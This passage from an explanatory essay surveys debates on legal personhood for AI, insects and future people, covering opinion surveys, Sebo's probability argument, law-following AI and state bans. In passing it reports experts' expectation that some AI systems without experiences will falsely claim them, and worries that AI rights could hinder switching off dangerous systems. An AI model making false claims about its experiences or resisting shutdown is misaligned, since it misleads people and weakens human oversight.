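| Unions | 74.6% | 51.9% | 1.4 |
| Corporations | 54.0% | 40.3% | 1.3 |

The gap on AI has two plausible explanations. The professors' questionnaire did not say that the AI was sentient, so some professors may have pictured a non-sentient system, such as a chess program. Alternatively, lawyers may understand personhood differently from other people. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter prefer the second explanation because the professors also gave lower figures for other groups, whose descriptions were nearly identical in the two surveys.

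A general difference between lawyers and the public would explain why the professors' figures are lower in every row of the table, but it seems to explain only part of the gap on AI. The public's figure for AI is five times the professors', while for every other group it is less than twice as high. In percentage points, though, the gap on people in the far future is just as large as the gap on AI. The missing reference to sentience probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap on AI. More than a third of the academics in the global survey saw a basis for standing when asked to assume sentience, which fits this explanation, though that survey asked a different question of a different sample. Asking one group of law professors about "AI" and another about "sentient AI" would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

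The 6.5% evidently reflects the professors' views on whom the law *ought* to treat as persons, not whom it already does. Most of them, 54.5%, rejected personhood for corporations, though they all know that corporations are legal persons. As a view of what the law ought to be, 30.5% for animals is surprisingly high, and Martínez and Tobia present it as a challenge to the assumption that hardly any legal expert takes animal personhood seriously. Only two participants listed animal law as a specialism, so animal lawyers did not inflate the figure.

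### Whether opinion should guide the law

Even if the figures are accurate, legal scholars disagree about whether they should affect the law. Some hold that the views of ordinary people ought to inform legal doctrine and policy, a position called the folk law thesis. Others would leave more to experts. Martínez and Winter do not settle the question, but they conclude that if lay opinion does count, legislators should protect sentient AI well beyond the current level. They would do so by some means other than personhood or standing, because most respondents endorsed neither. Martínez and Winter leave it to later research to identify those means.

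Martínez and Winter made a stronger claim about future generations. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), which they wrote for the same Verfassungsblog debate as Stawasz and Sebo's post, draws on both surveys and concludes that legal longtermism is "a democratic mandate". The same reasoning would imply that the American public has given a mandate to cut the protection of corporations by 32 points and to protect animals more than people in the far future. Only 41% of the same respondents would let people in the far future sue. Respondents also gave their ratings without having to say how much more they would pay for eggs, or which group should lose when interests conflict.

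Expert opinion has a better claim to count as evidence, but a limited one. Martínez and Tobia compare law with economics and climate science, where a strong expert consensus counts in favour of a view, but add that nobody should settle a question of legal theory by checking what 51% of professors accept. Law professors are experts on what personhood does in law, but they have no special knowledge of whether a machine or a shrimp can suffer, which many disputes about nonhumans depend on.

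The project's authors followed up the results on future people in two publications. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) argue that experts and the public widely endorse more protection for the long-term future. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports a survey of 2,938 people in ten countries. Respondents broadly favoured more legal protection for future humans, and personhood and standing for some of them.

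### What experts expected in 2025

Opinions about AI are more likely to have changed since 2021 than opinions about animals. The respondents answered about a year before ChatGPT was released, when few of them could have had a long conversation with a machine. A reader of the Verfassungsblog post had objected in the comments, more generally, that laws made to protect the future presuppose that moral views will stay the same.

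*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is more recent, but consists mostly of expert forecasts rather than public opinion. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The paper also cites a 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Caviola and Saad warn that their own sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

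The experts then imagined that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and predicted how the public would react over the following ten years. They expected moderate support for basic protection from harm and only limited support for full civil rights. The 2021 respondents had similarly wanted a middling level of protection for sentient AI but mostly declined to grant it personhood or standing.

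In 2021 Martínez and Winter told people to assume that the AI was sentient. The experts, by contrast, expected the public to be divided over whether digital minds exist at all, and to greatly underestimate how much suffering or pleasure those minds could feel. If only about a third of people would let an AI sue when told to assume that it can feel, fewer would probably do so when they are unsure.

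Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. Most of the experts expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim, consistently and without prompting, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. The 2021 questionnaire only named AI as an item in a list and didn't describe it making such claims. People might sympathize more with a system that argues for its own protection, or they might suspect it of manipulation. Their doubts would sometimes be justified, since the experts also thought that a minority of systems with no experiences would systematically claim to have them.

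## Sebo's argument for the legal personhood of insects and AI systems

Jeff Sebo has tried to work out what the law should do while nobody knows whether a bee or a computer program suffers. The agenda he co-wrote had asked whether the division into persons and things could protect all sentient beings. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, published in the journal *Animal Law* in 2025, he argues that a legal system with only those two categories should count many insects and some future AI systems as persons. The article is his own work, although his biographical note lists him as a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI.

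### A person with very few rights

For Sebo, a legal person is anyone who holds at least one legal right or duty, and even a weak right is enough. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person because it has rights, although it has no duties.

Rights differ in content because interests differ. A mouse can communicate, so it might have a right to free speech in a very general sense, but it makes no sense to ask whether it has a right to practise journalism. Rights also differ in strength. Mice and humans both have an interest in not suffering, but if human suffering can be more intense or last longer, letting a human suffer should require a stronger reason than letting a mouse suffer. Citizenship and other statuses add further rights, so legal personhood alone would not give an ant the right to vote.

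Personhood in this sense means much less than the word suggests. Sebo argues that if the law keeps only two categories, many insects and some future AI systems should be classed as persons, because they merit at least minimal protection for their own sakes. If legislators add a third category, he would accept putting these beings there. He prefers two categories, but describes this view as "lightly held".

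### One chance in a thousand

Sebo suggests that a drunk driver might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing or injuring somebody on a single trip, but everyone agrees that the risk matters. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh such risks. One version of the precautionary principle holds that someone who is unsure whether a policy would kill 10,000 people should assume that it would. The expected value principle counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people as ten deaths. Some philosophers would not ignore any risk, however small, while others would ignore risks below a cut-off, with proposals ranging from one in ten thousand down to one in ten quadrillion. A risk of one in a thousand is above all of these cut-offs, so Sebo needs only the modest premise that a risk of that size deserves some weight.

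He applies the premise to the question of who matters. People are unsure which features give a being moral standing and which beings have those features. Sentience is the usual answer to the first question, but agency, the ability to set and pursue goals, might be enough without it. To judge which beings are sentient, researchers look for "markers", features that accompany sentience in humans. Some insects respond to painkillers as humans do, and some seem to weigh avoiding harm against other things they want, which suggests more than reflex. Behaviour is a poorer guide for AI systems, because developers design many to act like humans and apparently program some to deny having welfare.

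### The sum

Sebo then considers four views of what makes someone a legal person:

- **Species:** only members of *Homo sapiens* qualify. Sebo finds this implausible, since nobody needs a genetic test to know that they have a right to life.
- **Contracts:** rights come from an agreement among members of society.
- **Communities:** rights come from belonging to a group with shared beliefs, values or practices.
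- **Capacities:** rights come from what a being can do or feel.

The last three views each have a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger versions require rational agreement, full participation in a complex culture, or the ability to assess one's own beliefs rationally. These exclude insects, but Sebo rejects them because they also exclude babies and some adults with cognitive disabilities. On the weaker versions, people can agree to give rights to those who cannot make agreements, simple shared practices can make a community, and sentience or basic agency is a sufficient capacity. Bees, which learn from one another, might qualify on any of the three.

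To show how little his conclusion demands, Sebo uses figures that he considers too sceptical:

| View | Chance that it is right | Chance that these beings qualify under it | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three stronger views | 3 × 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three weaker views | 3 × 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/64 |

The total is 3/64, or about one in twenty, which is nearly fifty times the threshold of one in a thousand. To bring it below the threshold without changing the other figures, a sceptic would have to put the chance that insects qualify under the weaker views below about 1 in 375 (3/8 × 1/375 = 1/1000), which means being more than 99.7% sure that they do not.

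However, doubts about both figures compound because the figures are multiplied together. Someone who gives the three weaker views a combined chance of 5%, and insects a 1% chance of qualifying under them, would get a total of one in 2,000. For AI, one-eighth may be too low. In a survey mentioned in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Using 25% would double Sebo's total to about 9%, though an inner experience need not include pleasure or pain.

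A lawyer might object to the first column more than to the second, because it rests on the assumption that a theory of legal personhood can be correct in roughly the way a theory of insect brains can. Sebo says he is concerned with rights that exist independently of human law, like the "unalienable" ones in the American Declaration of Independence. Many lawyers think legal rights exist only where legislatures and courts create them. These lawyers can read the sum as an estimate of what the law *ought* to be, but not as evidence that insects are already persons.

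### Whether a chance is enough

A one-in-twenty chance that a being deserves personhood is a good reason to treat it with care, but less clearly a reason to grant it personhood. The law bans drunk driving to reduce the risk of deaths, but it doesn't treat every drunk driver as a killer. British legislators took a similar approach to octopuses and crabs. After a 2021 report by Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics found a realistic possibility that these animals are sentient, the United Kingdom brought them under its animal sentience law in 2022 without making them legal persons.

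Under Sebo's definition, a being has a right, and is therefore a person, if the law protects it for its own sake by giving it a claim that courts must consider. But the law could also protect insects without giving them such a claim, for example by banning farmers from shredding them alive and letting only the state enforce the ban. Personhood would improve on this if the state neglected enforcement and someone else could sue on the insects' behalf. Whether it would work that way depends on courts, budgets and who volunteers to sue, none of which can be inferred from the probability that insects are sentient.

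### Demands, disruption and the slippery slope

About one quintillion insects are alive at any time, or some 120 million for each human. Sebo expects readers to object that no legal system could cope with so many persons. He replies that insects' rights may be few and weak, and may give way to more important interests, as even a human's right to life gives way in self-defence. A judge could hear the claims of billions of insects or chatbots together, in "the ultimate class action lawsuit". He adds that treating vulnerable humans properly is also demanding. If the task is still impossible, Sebo concludes that the world is tragic, but that this doesn't make insects nonpersons, since the many people whom courts fail are still persons.

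The last reply is right about what beings deserve, but a legal status also has to work in practice. People kill quadrillions of wild insects a year to protect crops and for other purposes, and a right that farmers could override whenever they need to spray would protect insects very little. The case for rights is stronger on insect farms, where people kill about a trillion insects a year by methods such as boiling, freezing and shredding. A rule requiring quicker deaths might be fairly cheap, but ordinary regulation could impose it. Sebo himself says that his argument has "few, if any, immediate practical implications".

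Sebo also considers the objection that treating insects and AI systems as legal persons would disrupt the concept of a person. He answers that adults and children are both legal persons, yet nobody makes children pay taxes or adults attend school. If the word "person" still misleads people, he suggests, lawyers could say "subject" instead.

In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), lawyers for an elephant named Happy asked New York's highest court for habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention. Prall recounts that five judges held that the remedy protects the liberty of human beings, while two dissenters thought Happy had a right to liberty whether or not she was a person. The majority also feared a different kind of disruption, in which rights for one elephant would lead to other rights and to rights for other animals. In a 1963 cockfighting case that Kanet quotes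 in *Legal Patiency*, a judge had a similar worry and imagined the law prosecuting "every lady who might impale a butterfly".

Advocates for elephants usually reply that the law can draw a line well before insects. Sebo thinks they should also argue that insect and AI rights would be bearable, because a line drawn to win one case may block the next. He proposes "diving down the slippery slope headfirst". His position is consistent, but it's risky for Happy's lawyers, because a judge who fears that elephant rights lead to insect rights can now cite a prominent supporter of elephant rights who agrees that they do.

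### Other ways to protect animals

The legal scholar Richard Cupp would deny animals legal personhood and rely instead on human responsibility for them. In passages that Sebo quotes, Cupp writes that society normally expects persons to bear responsibilities as well as hold rights, and warns that animal personhood has no "clear or even fuzzy line" to limit it. Babies are an obvious difficulty because they bear no responsibilities, but Cupp seems to answer that they belong to a human community in which responsibility is the norm. This would make babies persons but not elephants. However, it bases personhood on group membership, while Sebo thinks only a being's own features or relationships can be the basis for it.

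Prall wants courts and legislatures to start with rights. He follows the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who sees personhood as a bundle of elements such as basic rights and standing, so that a single right does not make its holder a person. Prall argues that sentient animals should first get rights to bodily integrity, some degree of liberty and probably life, and that personhood may follow later. The dissenters in Happy's case reasoned similarly. This approach has a practical advantage over Sebo's, because a judge can free an elephant without calling her a person.

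Other scholars propose a middle category, often called "quasi-person". Sebo lists France, the United Kingdom, Mexico City and Québec among the places that already have something like it. He objects that quasi-persons are really persons if they have rights that reflect their interests, and really nonpersons if they don't. Kanet's survey of such laws supports the second point, since she finds that new labels such as "sentient being" have not given animals any civil rights.

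Kanet's own category, the "legal patient", would give animals a right against unjustified bodily harm and a right to sue through a guardian. If a dog broke a leg because its owner made it fight, a court would appoint a guardian and a lawyer for the dog, and the owner would pay towards its treatment and a new home. Courts already do much of this for children. A 2016 Connecticut law also lets volunteer lawyers and law students speak for cats and dogs in cruelty cases, which suggests that the burden on courts could be manageable, at least for pets.

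Kanet's dog already counts as a person under Sebo's definition, so their disagreement about dogs is mainly about terminology. They differ more on which beings to include. Kanet covers animals with "non-borderline sentience", which would probably exclude most insects for now, while Sebo would include any being with a realistic chance of being sentient. Kanet also answers the slippery slope objection by drawing the line at sentience. That works for dogs, but people dispute whether ants are sentient.

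### Duties without rights

Sebo's colleagues at LawAI have developed the idea of law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders, above all in government, where officials might otherwise use obedient software to abuse their power. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, who co-founded the LPP, co-wrote the paper.

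The law imposes duties on persons, and O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, remarks that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. He would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. A simpler option would be to treat an AI as having broken the law whenever a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. O'Keefe prefers real duties because AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, and because some future laws will apply only to AI. Real duties would also help victims sue the people behind an agent, since an employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee has breached a legal duty.

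O'Keefe describes personhood as a bundle of duties and rights, and takes no position on whether AI should have it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) calls legal actorship without personhood the proposal's central innovation. Such actorship is impossible under Sebo's definition, because a single duty makes its holder a person. An ant with one right and an AI agent with a hundred duties and no rights would both be persons in his sense, but only the ant would have any protection. O'Keefe does think that recognising AI agents for one purpose would make it easier to grant them rights later.

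The ability to bear legal duties also affects the comparison between animals and AI. O'Keefe and colleagues note that in 2014 a New York appeals court rejected a chimpanzee's claim partly because chimpanzees cannot bear such duties. Unlike a bee, an AI agent built to obey the law could meet that requirement. On Cupp's view too, some AI systems might one day have a better claim to personhood than any animal, whether or not they feel anything.

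### The critics of AI personhood

Most of the recent opposition concerns AI, and much of it is about human safety. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that natural personhood, the kind humans have, requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even conscious ones would lack this kind of consciousness, partly because advanced systems work as swarms. This is a serious problem for AI rights. Ants are easier to count because each has its own body, but if a company runs a thousand copies of a model and then merges their work, it is hard to say how many right-holders there were.

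Hoel and Aguirre also recommend designing networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Sebo could welcome this, since it would lower the chance that people wrong an AI system. If designers could reduce that chance below his threshold, his argument would no longer apply to their systems.

Their other main claim is that almost any rights for AI would be a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have worried that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law already balances fundamental rights against public safety. They think it would allow a mandatory off-switch that suspends a system and stores its state, even if the system were a natural person, though permanent deletion would be harder to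 justify. This answers the worry about off-switches but not the broader one about humans losing power. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates huge numbers of digital persons with the right to vote. Sebo's minimal rights would not include voting, so the danger depends on whether legislators could stop at minimal rights.

Some critics object to a different kind of personhood, the kind that corporations have. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split a risky business among many that have hardly any money. If one caused harm, its victims could collect little. This is a strong argument against giving AI entities limited liability. It has little force against a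 right not to suffer, because such a right would not protect any owner's assets.

### States that have ruled it out

American legislators have mostly not separated these kinds of personhood. By September 2026, according to AI Frontiers, legislators in twelve states had introduced bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had banned AI personhood. The earliest bans were aimed mainly at rights for animals and nature, with AI almost an afterthought. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) rules out both of Sebo's cases, insects and AI systems. It bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things.

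Newer bills focus on AI. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, which would also declare that no AI system is conscious, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Other legislators want to keep companies from blaming their software. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability. Legislators could ban using AI to avoid liability without deciding whether an AI system might ever deserve protection.

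Utah's ban may go further than its supporters intended. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024), it defines personhood as having any legal rights or duties, which is almost exactly Sebo's definition. Read literally, the ban would stop Utah's courts from recognising LawAI's legal actors as well as Sebo's persons. A law meant to keep AI accountable could therefore prevent a court from holding an AI agent to a duty. The Nonhuman Rights Project has sued, arguing that the courts, not the legislature, should decide who is a person. The state asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in June 2026.

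Sebo's calculation is a stronger argument against these bans than for personhood. Someone can think that a one-in-twenty chance is too low to justify making an ant or a chatbot a legal person today, but too high to justify a permanent ban. None of the state laws and bills that Tony Rost discusses in The Regulatory Review has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. Rost suggests a ban that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it, or one that they must reconsider if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.
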